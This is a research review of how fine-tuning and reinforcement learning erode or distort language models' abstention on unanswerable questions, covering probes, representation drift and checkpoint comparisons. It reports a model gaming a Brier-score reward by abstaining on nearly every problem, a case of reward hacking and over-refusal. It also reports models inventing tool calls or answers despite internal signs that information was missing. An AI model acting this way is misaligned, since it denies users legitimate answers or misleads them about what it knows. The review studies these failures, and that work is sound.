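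A badly chosen reward can have the opposite effect and make a model abstain on almost every problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests rewards intended to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Before training on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B abstained 3.1% of the time. After training, it abstained 99.9% of the time when the reward was log loss and 98.8% when it was the Brier score, both standard measures of calibration. With modified versions of these rewards, it abstained less than 1% of the time.

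The formula for the Brier score may explain this. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.24. A model that replies "I don't know" with zero confidence is certain to be marked wrong, so it has no penalty. Unless the reward also favours correct answers, abstaining on everything gets a perfect score. In these abstentions, the model rarely suggested that the problem itself was unanswerable, so it had not become better at finding flawed questions.

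### Learning from reasoning traces

Developers can also teach a model to reason by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that another model wrote. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the chat models they came from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
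| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Abstention recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report this as an average drop of 24%, meaning percentage points. Relative to the starting levels, recall fell by about 30% and 39%. F1 also fell.

Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training. One question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but it gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its other end. s1.1 identified the length as missing, tried several values, and chose 6√2 metres per second from the four options. The distilled Llama model's recall fell on all four mathematics and science sets, while its accuracy improved only on the two multiple-choice sets. The original model was already more than 97% accurate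 on the other two.

Neither comparison tests reinforcement learning alone, because neither model was directly trained with rewards. DeepSeek R1, which generated the traces for the distilled Llama model, was trained with rewards, and the traces may have passed some of its behavior to the smaller model. But training on worked solutions that end in definite answers could by itself teach a model to answer unanswerable questions, as training on invented contracts did in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. In the Tülu 3 models, where Kirichenko and colleagues could isolate the reinforcement learning stage, recall fell by only 1 or 2 points.

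The test setup may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers allowed the reasoning models about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, then forced a final answer. For s1.1, they did this by inserting the words "Final Answer:", which may encourage a definite reply. The ordinary chat models did not get this cue.

DeepSeek's full-size models offer another comparison, this time with a reasoning model that was itself trained with rewards. DeepSeek built R1 and its chat model V3 from the same base model, and R1's training included GRPO with rewards for correct final answers. Liang and colleagues tested both models on Abstain-Test and on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test.

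| Model and test | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Abstain-Test | 58.4% | 10.9% | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Abstain-Test | 52.2% | 8.5% | 1.43 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Abstain-QA | 31.2% | 4.3% | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Abstain-QA | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.54 | 2.11 |

R1 abstained slightly less on Abstain-Test and was much more likely to answer on Abstain-QA, but on both tests it was no worse at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It never abstained on the unanswerable Abstain-QA questions drawn from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Abstain-QA combines exam questions with obscure facts about South Indian music and general knowledge, so a single *d*′ for the whole test is only a rough measure. Like the result for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, these figures suggest that training for reasoning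 mainly makes models more likely to answer.

### Thinking for longer

A reasoning model's behaviour also depends on how much reasoning it generates before it answers, which researchers can vary without changing its weights. Kirichenko and colleagues capped s1.1's reasoning at 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and then made it give a final answer. Accuracy improved as the limit rose, but abstention recall did not improve on GSM8K-Abstain, their set of school mathematics problems with missing facts, and it fell on UMWP.

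The distilled Llama model showed the same pattern on the two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain. On the other two sets, it usually finished well before the token limit, often in fewer than 512 tokens, so raising the limit could make little difference.

The model may have had higher recall with short limits because it was cut off, not because it recognised more of the unanswerable questions. If it has not finished working after 512 tokens, it may say that it cannot determine the answer, and it would then abstain more often on answerable questions too. Accuracy on the answerable questions was lower at the short limits, which fits this explanation. The false-abstention rate at each limit would show whether it is right, but Kirichenko and colleagues do not report it.

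OpenAI's o1 has a setting for reasoning effort, and changing it had no consistent effect on abstention recall.

| Reasoning effort | GPQA-Abstain | GSM8K-Abstain | MMLU-Math-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Recall was highest at medium effort on the science questions of GPQA-Abstain and changed by at most 3 points on the mathematics sets. OpenAI does not disclose how the effort setting works, so the results cannot show whether o1 thought longer on each question at higher effort.

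o1 is also an exception to the idea that reasoning models abstain less. Its average recall across AbstentionBench was 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69 and equal to that of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, although its accuracy was among the highest. Nor do accuracy and abstention always pull in opposite directions. Across the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones abstained better on GSM8K-Abstain. On questions whose answers had gone out of date, the more accurate models abstained less.

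### Other reasoning models

Some reasoning models abstain on most unanswerable mathematics problems when the prompt encourages it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five reasoning models not to introduce assumptions and to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

| Model | Abstained on SUM | Abstained on UMWP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 31% |
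| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 82% |

Training for reasoning does not always leave a model unable to abstain. On UMWP, the models trained by Shi and colleagues abstained at most 8% of the time, but Qwen3-14B, which Liu and colleagues tested, correctly explained what was wrong with 77% of the problems. Liu and colleagues did not test the models before reasoning training, however, so the training could still have lowered these rates.

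The Qwen3 models did much better than the older distilled models, even at a similar size. The two groups' training differed in many ways, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one change. Yin and colleagues also found that, when no tool was available, Qwen3 invented answers and tool calls only slightly more often with its thinking mode on than with it off.

Many of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded came from models that ran out of their 10,000 tokens while reworking the problem, rather than from wrong answers. These models had often noticed that information was missing. Models generally reason for longer on unanswerable problems. On UMWP, for example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used an average of 1,829 tokens on unanswerable problems and 613 on answerable ones.

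Researchers score these unfinished responses differently. Liu and colleagues count them as failures to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, counts them as abstentions, and Thakur and colleagues exclude them. A chat model that replies in a few sentences rarely runs out of tokens, so the choice of scoring method mostly affects the reasoning model's score. When the two models are compared, this choice could make the same training appear to reduce or increase abstention.

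## What changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model may answer a question it used to decline for either of two reasons. Training may have removed the internal signal that distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or the signal may remain but no longer lead the model to abstain.

When a model answers everything, researchers can't tell from its responses which has happened, so they look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each word fragment, Llama3-8B-Instruct carries a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses it to score every possible next fragment.

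Researchers often study these changes with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether a question is answerable. Suppose a probe works on the original model. If a new probe trained on the fine-tuned copy fails, the signal has probably gone, or at least is no longer in a form that a simple classifier can read. If the new probe works but the copy still answers everything, the signal is present but unused. If the new probe works on the copy but the old one doesn't, fine-tuning has changed how the activations encode the signal, and later layers may no longer pick it up. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

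### Overlap after training on invented contracts

The best-known evidence for a lost signal comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared activations in Llama3-8B-Instruct with those in copies trained on the invented contracts. They used questions about well-known facts ("Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?"), the contracts and the invented authors. For each question, they took the final layer's activations at the last word fragment.

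The activations have 4,096 dimensions, too many to plot, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions from the activations on their 187 questions about made-up things, then plotted the activations on all the other questions along the same directions.

In the original model, the known facts were clearly separate from the contracts and the authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped, and LoRA also reduced the separation. Because the model had now learned the contracts, they were expected to move toward the known facts. The authors moved too, which is worrying because the model had learned nothing about them. In a copy trained with Shen and colleagues' method, which preserved abstention, the authors stayed separate.

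The overlap in the plots is consistent with a lost signal, but it is weak evidence for one. Groups that overlap in a few dimensions may still be separate in others. The plotted directions also came from differences among made-up questions, not from the contrast between answerable and unanswerable ones, so they may not be the directions that matter most. A probe that uses all 4,096 dimensions would be a better test.

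A bigger problem is where the activations are measured. In the final layer, at the last token of the prompt, the model has nearly chosen the first word of its response. If it is about to give a short, definite answer to all three kinds of question, the activations there may look alike even if they differed in earlier layers. The same overlap could therefore appear if the model still detected unanswerable questions but didn't use that signal. Shen and colleagues publish plots for every layer but base their argument on the final one.

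### What the bound shows

Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to care about representation drift, the change in a model's activations on the same input. Let *h*₀(*Q*) be the original model's final activations on an unknown question *Q*, and *h*(*Q*) those of the fine-tuned copy. Multiplying either by a matrix *W* gives the scores for the next word. Let *S* be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly those scores favour abstaining, such as the total probability of openings like "I'm not aware". The abstention score, EA, is the average of *S* over many unknown questions. Then

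|EA(after) − EA(before)| ≤ *L* × ‖*W*‖ × average of ‖*h*(*Q*) − *h*₀(*Q*)‖.

The abstention score changes by at most a constant, *L* × ‖*W*‖, times the average distance that the final activations have moved. ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a list of numbers, and *L* is the most that *S* can change when the word scores change by one unit. If the activations on a question move by a distance *d*, the word scores change by at most ‖*W*‖ × *d*, so *S* changes by at most *L* × ‖*W*‖ × *d*. Averaging over the questions gives the bound.

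Suppose the constant is 0.05 (an invented value), so the abstention score can change by at most 0.05 for each unit the activations move on average. For the score to fall from 0.95 to 0.05, the activations must move by an average of at least 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 units. If they move by an average of only 2 units, the score can change by at most 0.10.

A displacement of 18 units allows abstention to fall by 0.90 but doesn't require it to fall at all. The activations might instead move in a direction that only changes how the model apologises, such as in fewer words or in French.

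The bound also doesn't show that displacement causes the loss. The model computes its word scores from these activations, so any change in what it is about to write must appear in them, whatever the cause. The bound holds whether the model has lost the signal or still has it but doesn't use it.

It also depends on two simplifications. First, it uses the same *W* before and after training, but full fine-tuning can change *W*, which could lower the abstention score even if *h* stayed the same. Second, it concerns a smooth score, not the words a model produces. If the original model was only slightly more likely to apologise than to answer, a small shift in *h* could change the whole response.

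Shen and colleagues provide more evidence about cause by training copies of the model on the contracts with different shares of the weights frozen. The more weights they froze, the less the activations on unseen questions moved, and the better abstention generally survived. The activations on the contract questions still moved a long way, so the copies could still learn. The activations on unseen questions hardly moved along a direction that Shen and colleagues associate with abstention.

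The researchers set the share of frozen weights themselves, so this is better evidence that limiting drift helps than a comparison of finished models would be. It is not proof, because freezing weights changes the training in many ways at once. Abstention was highest with 80% of the weights frozen, and freezing more did not improve it, so the total amount of drift can't be the whole explanation.

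### Drift after reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues measured drift in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. For each model, the method computes how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. If *K* and *M* are the resulting tables of similarities, then

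CKA = HSIC(*K*, *M*) ÷ √[HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*M*, *M*)],

where HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. The result works much like a correlation: 1 means that both models arrange the inputs in the same way, and 0 means that the two arrangements are unrelated.

On mathematics problems, CKA between the original and trained models stayed above 0.9 in every layer. On requests that needed a missing tool, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. Yin and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning particularly disrupts how the model handles tools, which would help explain why training on mathematics made it invent more tool calls.

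Their appendix makes this harder to believe. They repeated the measurement on the model trained with SynTool, the dataset of tool problems, and found that CKA dropped to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers for both tool and mathematics problems. The two values also stayed close in the later layers. Training on tools therefore shifted the model's representations of both by similar amounts. Those shifts occurred while the model was getting much better at tool problems, so drift alone is not a sign of damage.

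The GSM8K comparison lacks a third group of inputs, such as ordinary questions with no mention of tools. Without one, nobody can tell whether training disturbed tool requests in particular or everything except mathematics.

CKA also misses any shift that moves every input's representation by the same amount in the same direction, because it centres the data first. A general increase in readiness to answer could be such a shift, so CKA could show little drift when abstention has collapsed. It could also show a lot of drift when abstention is intact.

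Yin and colleagues then looked for where successful and failed responses diverge inside the model. They collected the trained model's activations on identical requests that sometimes led to a correct response and sometimes to an invented tool call or result, and trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart. In the residual stream from layer 20 onward, the classifiers were more than 64% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. On the separate outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, which feed into the residual stream, average accuracy was only about 52% and 54%. They suggest that small differences build up from layer to layer, with no single component responsible.

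These classifiers can't show whether the model detects a missing tool, because the right tool was missing from every request. They learned only to predict how the model would respond. Their accuracy of 64% is modest, and the score is defined using the same responses for training and testing, which tends to inflate it. Without a matching result for the original model, it is unclear whether the model's training weakened the signal. Yin and colleagues say that their analysis is not a complete causal account.

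### Doubt in reasoning traces

Another place to look for an unused signal is the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final response, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty on unanswerable questions, even though the final answers were still definite.

This may mean that the models detected the problem and answered anyway, but their doubt is evidence of that only to the extent that it is more common on unanswerable questions. When the judge counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, precision fell, so the models also express doubt about questions they can answer. The drop was especially large for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question its own work. Kirichenko and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

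Liu and colleagues tested the idea more directly on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. They interrupted the five reasoning models partway through their working and told them to answer at once. The models correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions on more than half of the problems where they had otherwise run out of tokens. They also did so on a fair number of the problems where they had otherwise invented an answer, and larger models did so on more of them.

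Each problem had several interruptions, however, so an uncertain model had several chances to say "I don't know". To rule out lucky abstentions, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. But that request tells the model that the problem has a flaw, which makes the flaw easier to find than it would be unprompted.

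Their probes avoid this difficulty because they require no extra question. Liu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, sampling activations from throughout the models' reasoning. They used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer for each model. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the reasoning so far.

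The accuracy of predicting answerability from the activations rose steadily during reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models. The models' own decisions about whether to abstain were much less accurate. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems, so even if it never abstained on an answerable one, it would make the right decision on only about 58% of an evenly mixed set. For most of these models, the activations contained considerably more information about answerability than the responses did.

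Some of that information may come from the model's written reasoning. Once a model has written that a value seems to be missing, a probe can detect that remark in the activations at those words, so the late probe results are not independent of the doubts visible in the reasoning. The steady rise in accuracy also suggests that the models detect the flaw while working through the problem, rather than as soon as they read it.

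### Acting on the signal

If the signal is present but unused, prompting the model at the right moment should bring abstention back. Liu and colleagues tried this without changing any model's weights. They ran a probe while each model reasoned, and when the probe's estimate that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction. It said that there were signs of missing information and that the model must reply "I don't know" if its reasoning relied on anything undefined. They also had the model finish early.

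| Model | Abstained on unanswerable: before | Abstained on unanswerable: after | Accuracy on answerable: before | Accuracy on answerable: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Abstention rose sharply with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly explained what was wrong with 53% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14%, and the inserted instruction didn't name the specific flaw, so the models weren't simply repeating a phrase. The original prompt had already told the models to abstain on such problems, so the timing and the added hint seem to have caused the improvement. Stopping the same model early without the instruction raised abstention only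 to 26% and led to more invented answers.

This is the strongest evidence for an unused signal, but the model didn't act on it without help. The probe, trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind, triggered the intervention. Liu and colleagues don't report what happens if the same instruction appears in every problem, or at random points. If either also raised abstention without hurting accuracy, the gain would be due to the instruction and not the probe.

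The signal may be weak as well as ignored. Liu and colleagues interrupted the models and found lower confidence in the reply "I don't know" on problems where the models eventually failed than on those where they abstained correctly.

These experiments show that reasoning models retain some ability to detect unanswerable problems, but without results from before reasoning training, they don't show whether that training weakened it.

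### The same probe before and after training

Choosing between the two explanations requires running the same internal test before and after fine-tuning. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) provides such a test for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. The questions are multiple-choice, and one option is always "none of the above". That option is correct when a question is unanswerable, because the right answer is missing from the list, the other options don't fit the question, or the image doesn't match the question.

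Zhang fine-tuned the model on 677 answerable questions, none of which had "none of the above" as the right answer. Like the training on invented contracts, this trained the model only on answers, but it was much milder. The model's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 86.72% to 87.22%, and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell from 56.43% to 54.63%.

Zhang then trained a separate probe on each version of the model, using the scores for every possible first word of the response. If the probe put the chance that a question was answerable below a threshold, a program replaced the model's choice with "none of the above". The threshold was set on a separate set of questions. At a zero loss budget, the program used the highest threshold that overrode none of the model's correct answers in that set. At a 0.5% budget, it could override correct answers on up to 0.5% of the answerable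 questions.

| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Before answer training | After answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.43% | 54.63% |
| With the probe, zero loss budget | 67.85% | 61.94% |
| With the probe, 0.5% loss budget | 80.56% | 74.05% |

The probe still worked after training, but less well, which suggests that training weakened the signal but did not erase it. Before training, the probe caught 26% of the unanswerable questions that the model missed at the zero budget, and after training it caught 16%. At the 0.5% budget, it caught 55% before training and 43% after.

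Much of the signal clearly survived training. With a conventional threshold instead of a loss budget, the trained model and its probe together abstained on 92.16% of unanswerable questions, but lost 298 of the model's roughly 4,900 correct answers. The model's own decisions about when to abstain reflected far less of this information. That was probably true before training as well, since the original model also failed to abstain on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

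It is less certain that any of the signal was lost. The threshold at a zero budget depends on the single correct answer with the lowest score, so one odd question can move it a long way. When Zhang allowed a budget of 0.1%, the trained model's abstention rose to 66.83%, and the probe still overrode none of its correct answers on the 5,626 answerable test questions. That is almost as good as the original model's 67.85%, where the probe overrode two correct answers. So most of the drop at the zero budget could be due to where the threshold happened to fall. But abstention also fell by 6.5 points at the 0.5% budget, which is less sensitive to one odd question, so chance may not explain everything.

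Zhang lists three possible causes of the drop. The scores may have become worse at ranking answerable questions above unanswerable ones, which would be a loss of signal. The ranking may have survived while the scores shifted, so that a threshold chosen on one set of questions worked less well on another. Or the probe may have been less accurate because Zhang fitted it partly on the same 677 questions used for the answer training. The model would probably have been unusually confident on those questions, which would skew what the probe learned about answerable questions in general. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers only one model and one training run.

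### If the loss is partial

If fine-tuning weakens the signal without erasing it, both explanations are partly right. Lowering the model's threshold for abstaining would restore abstention on the unanswerable questions that its activations still separate from answerable ones. To abstain on the rest, the model would have to relearn the distinction or also decline many answerable questions.

It would also mean that a successful repair doesn't prove the signal is undamaged. With the probe at the zero budget, the fine-tuned image model abstained on 61.94% of unanswerable questions, more than the original model did without a probe. Only the comparison with the original model using a probe suggested that part of the signal might be missing.

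How much of the signal is lost and how much is merely unused may depend on how strongly the training discourages abstention. Zhang's training barely reduced abstention, while the contract training of Shen and colleagues eliminated it, so a signal that survives the first may not survive the second. Researchers could check this by training probes on every layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after the contract training and testing them on the invented authors. If the middle layers of the fine-tuned copy still separated the invented authors from known facts, the overlap in the final layer would reflect the answer the model was about to give rather than a failure to detect the difference.

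## Whether abstention degrades before other abilities

Two training runs can end with the same drops in ability but reach them in a different order. For example, two hypothetical runs could both cut abstention recall by 60 points and arithmetic accuracy by 10, but differ in which ability declines first.

| | Run A: recall | Run A: arithmetic | Run B: recall | Run B: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
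| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Step 100 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

To show that abstention degrades before other abilities, a study has to measure several abilities on the same series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. Testing only the first and last checkpoints would give identical results for runs A and B, with abstention declining more than arithmetic in both. But abstention degrades first only in run A, where it has largely collapsed by step 100 while arithmetic is intact. By the same step of run B, arithmetic has already suffered most of its eventual loss and abstention has barely declined.

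The scales have to be comparable too. A fall from 80% to 70% is a bigger loss on a four-option exam, where guessing scores 25%, than on a test of abstention, where the score can drop to zero. The exam score has lost 10 of its 55 points above chance (18%), and the abstention score has lost 10 of 80 (12.5%). A model that starts near the bottom of the scale can show almost no loss. Before any reasoning training, Llama 3.1 8B already failed on 99.7% of the requests that Yin and colleagues paired with an irrelevant tool. Difficulty also matters. If the unanswerable questions are borderline and the arithmetic is easy, a small change in the model may lower the abstention score without affecting the arithmetic score.

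Accuracy also depends on abstention, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B and 7B, two Qwen2.5 models with extra training in abstention. Their accuracy on answerable questions was less than half that of the original models (22.7% against 49.1% for the smaller, 24.5% against 57.9% for the larger). Declined questions account for roughly nine-tenths of the lost accuracy in both models, so the drop mostly reflects abstention rather than lost knowledge. The smaller model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions, and its original version had answered 43.2% of those 395 correctly. Conversely, training that makes a model decline less can raise its accuracy and hide a real loss of knowledge. A study of which ability degrades first should therefore compare accuracy on the questions that every checkpoint attempted.

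### Selective loss after tool training

The strongest evidence that abstention can fall while other abilities hold comes from the SynTool experiment, in which Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and call tools. Before and after training, they ran three more tests to check whether the rise in invented tool calls came only from the model becoming worse at following instructions in general.

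| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Change relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following basic instructions | 62.4 | 59.8 | −4% |
| ComplexBench | Following instructions with several constraints | 60.8 | 59.4 | −2% |
| BFCL multi-turn | Calling tools over several turns | 13.6 | 23.5 | +73% |

Over the same training, the model's accuracy on requests with no available tool fell by 85% of its starting value. A general decline in following instructions can't explain a gap that wide. The improvement on BFCL, which uses tools and scenarios absent from the training data, also rules out a general decline in handling tools.

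However, the experiment doesn't show whether abstention degraded before instruction following. Yin and colleagues measured hallucination and the SynTool reward every 100 steps, and both rose, but they measured instruction following only at the start and end of training. Running IFEval and ComplexBench on the saved checkpoints would supply the intermediate scores, but the losses of 2.6 and 1.4 points are so small that it would still be hard to tell when they began.

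It is also doubtful that this comparison between abilities was fair. The SynTool reward discourages saying that a tool is missing, but it doesn't discourage following instructions and may even encourage it. Abstention may therefore have collapsed because the training opposed it, not because it is more fragile than other behaviours. A fairer test would track another behaviour that the reward also opposes, such as answering an easy question directly when a tool is available. If that behaviour declined much less than abstention did, this would suggest that abstention is especially fragile.

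### The Tülu 3 checkpoints

Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy and abstention recall after each stage of the Tülu 3 models' post-training. Abstention mostly rose with further training, which suggests that it isn't always the first ability to degrade.

| Checkpoint | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
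| After preference optimisation | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

In the larger model, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation each raised both accuracy and abstention recall. In the smaller one, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23 points but barely changed average recall, although recall rose in most of the six scenarios. The last stage fits slightly better with the idea that abstention degrades first, since recall fell by 1 or 2 points while accuracy held steady or rose by 1. But these changes are very small and come from one training run at each size. The base models' scores may also be less reliable, because Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge only on responses from chat models.

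The clear exception to the upward trend is the sharp drop on underspecified context during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to a shortage of such prompts in the training data. They attribute the drop in the last stage to a reward for clear-cut correct answers, which they say unduly influences how the model treats uncertain questions.

A detail in their appendices supports the first explanation. Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench also takes test questions from CoCoNot, but none for its underspecified context scenario. So recall rose in scenarios where the model had been trained on similar questions and fell in the one where it had not. The overlap may inflate the gains, but the drop suggests that supervised fine-tuning may reduce abstention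 when the data doesn't teach it.

Meta also post-trained the same base models and deliberately taught them to abstain. Its 8B chat model has a recall of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.51 and 0.75 for the finished Tülu model. The two sets of training data therefore produced quite different levels of abstention from the same base model. At 70B, recall is nearly the same (0.64 for Meta's model and 0.66 for Tülu), so the choice of data doesn't always matter this much.

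Liang and colleagues come closest to the design needed to test whether abstention degrades first. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions in the mix, and recorded at successive steps how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions, how often it correctly explained what was missing, and how accurately it answered the rest. All three measures rose together, and accuracy rose least. Abstention can therefore grow during reinforcement learning without reducing accuracy, but this result can't show which ability degrades first, because none did. The same measures for their comparison model, which trained without unanswerable questions, would be more informative.

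Fine-tuning can even create abstention where none is needed. Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four of Google's open Gemma 4 models. They conclude that instruction tuning gives rise to a tendency to pick an added "Unknown" option on true-or-false questions that have definite answers, and that this tendency is weaker in larger models.

### Why a late-learned behaviour might be fragile

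Developers usually teach abstention near the end of training, which may make it easier to forget. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied how the timing of learning affects forgetting in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, then trained them on a target such as writing about music or following instructions. For some models, they had also mixed the target data into the web text. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on something else, such as chemistry, and measured how much of the target ability remained.

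In a controlled comparison, models with and without early exposure to music performed about equally well on it once they had trained until they stopped improving. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music. Their performance just before fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to how much they would retain.

Their explanation rests on a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network, in which each feature can be treated separately. Suppose the strength of a feature is *a* × *b*, with one factor from each layer. If *s* is the strength that a task requires and *v* is how much the task's inputs vary along that feature, the feature contributes *v*(*ab* − *s*)² to the loss. Training changes *a* in proportion to

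2*v*(*ab* − *s*)*b*,

and changes *b* in the same way with *a* and *b* swapped. This is zero in two cases that matter here:

- If *a* and *b* are both zero, the feature never starts to grow. A model that hasn't met the target during pretraining has no features of its own for it, so it can learn the target only by altering features that other tasks share. Later fine-tuning alters them again.
- If *v* is zero, because the later task doesn't use the feature, fine-tuning leaves it alone. A model with early exposure has such features, so part of what it learned is out of reach of the later training.

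Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear model, the open language model OLMo-2-7B. They fine-tuned its supervised version on chemistry text and tested it on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 supervised data before and after. The model forgot more of the examples whose responses the base model had assigned low probability. Among examples that the supervised model had learned equally well, it forgot those with high-probability responses about a quarter as much as those with low-probability responses.

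Applying this to abstention is an inference. A base model may well assign low probability to a reply such as "I'm not aware of any information about that", since people who write on the web seldom answer a question just to say they can't. But the base models in the Tülu series already abstained on nearly half of the questions that called for it, so the behaviour doesn't come entirely from post-training. Feng and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the example responses, not abstention, and that probability can fall without changing what the model writes. For the last stage, they studied only supervised fine-tuning. In one of their larger pipelines, with instruction following as the target, early exposure didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the target and learning the new task.

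Their data could allow a direct check, because the Tülu mixture contains abstention examples. A researcher could compare how much the model forgot of these examples with how much it forgot of others to which the base model assigned equally low probability. If it forgot both about equally, abstention would be fragile only because it is unfamiliar.

Late learning can't fully explain selective loss, though. Chat models also learn to follow instructions largely in post-training, and that ability hardly declined in the SynTool experiment. Learning a behaviour late may affect how easily it is lost, but what the new training rewards seems to determine which behaviour it discourages.

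Abstention may also be fragile because some of it is a superficial habit. Ling and colleagues examined cases in which a model had needlessly chosen "Unknown" and found that in 40.6% of them, the written reasoning had already reached the correct answer. They argue that the later layers override an answer the model has worked out. Fine-tuning might easily remove such a habit, which would be an improvement in these cases. Abstention on questions with no answer may not work the same way.

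### Comparison with safety refusals

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tracked how refusals of harmful requests change during fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using LoRA with four settings. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 safety prompts. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they also measured accuracy on the task.

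Accuracy rose throughout training in nearly every case. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced more harmful responses on average. Testing after one pass would therefore have shown more damage than testing only the final models.

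The early dip in refusal doesn't show that refusal degrades before other abilities. It came while the model was still improving at its task, much as advocates of "abstention first" would expect, but the model was being trained on that task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues would also have had to track abilities that the training didn't target.

Abstention may not recover in the same way. Shen and colleagues trained their models almost to the point of memorising the invented contracts, and the fully fine-tuned copies showed no sign of recovery. But the two studies used very different data, and neither measured both behaviours on the same checkpoints.

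Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement problem that could affect studies of abstention. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, which judged the responses, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a bare "B" gives no harmful help. The models had lost the ability to write a coherent reply, which Llama Guard misclassified as a loss of safety. A model that answers an unanswerable question with "B" has failed to abstain, but it may also have lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation. A study that doesn't test for this could report a selective loss of abstention when the model had lost other abilities too.

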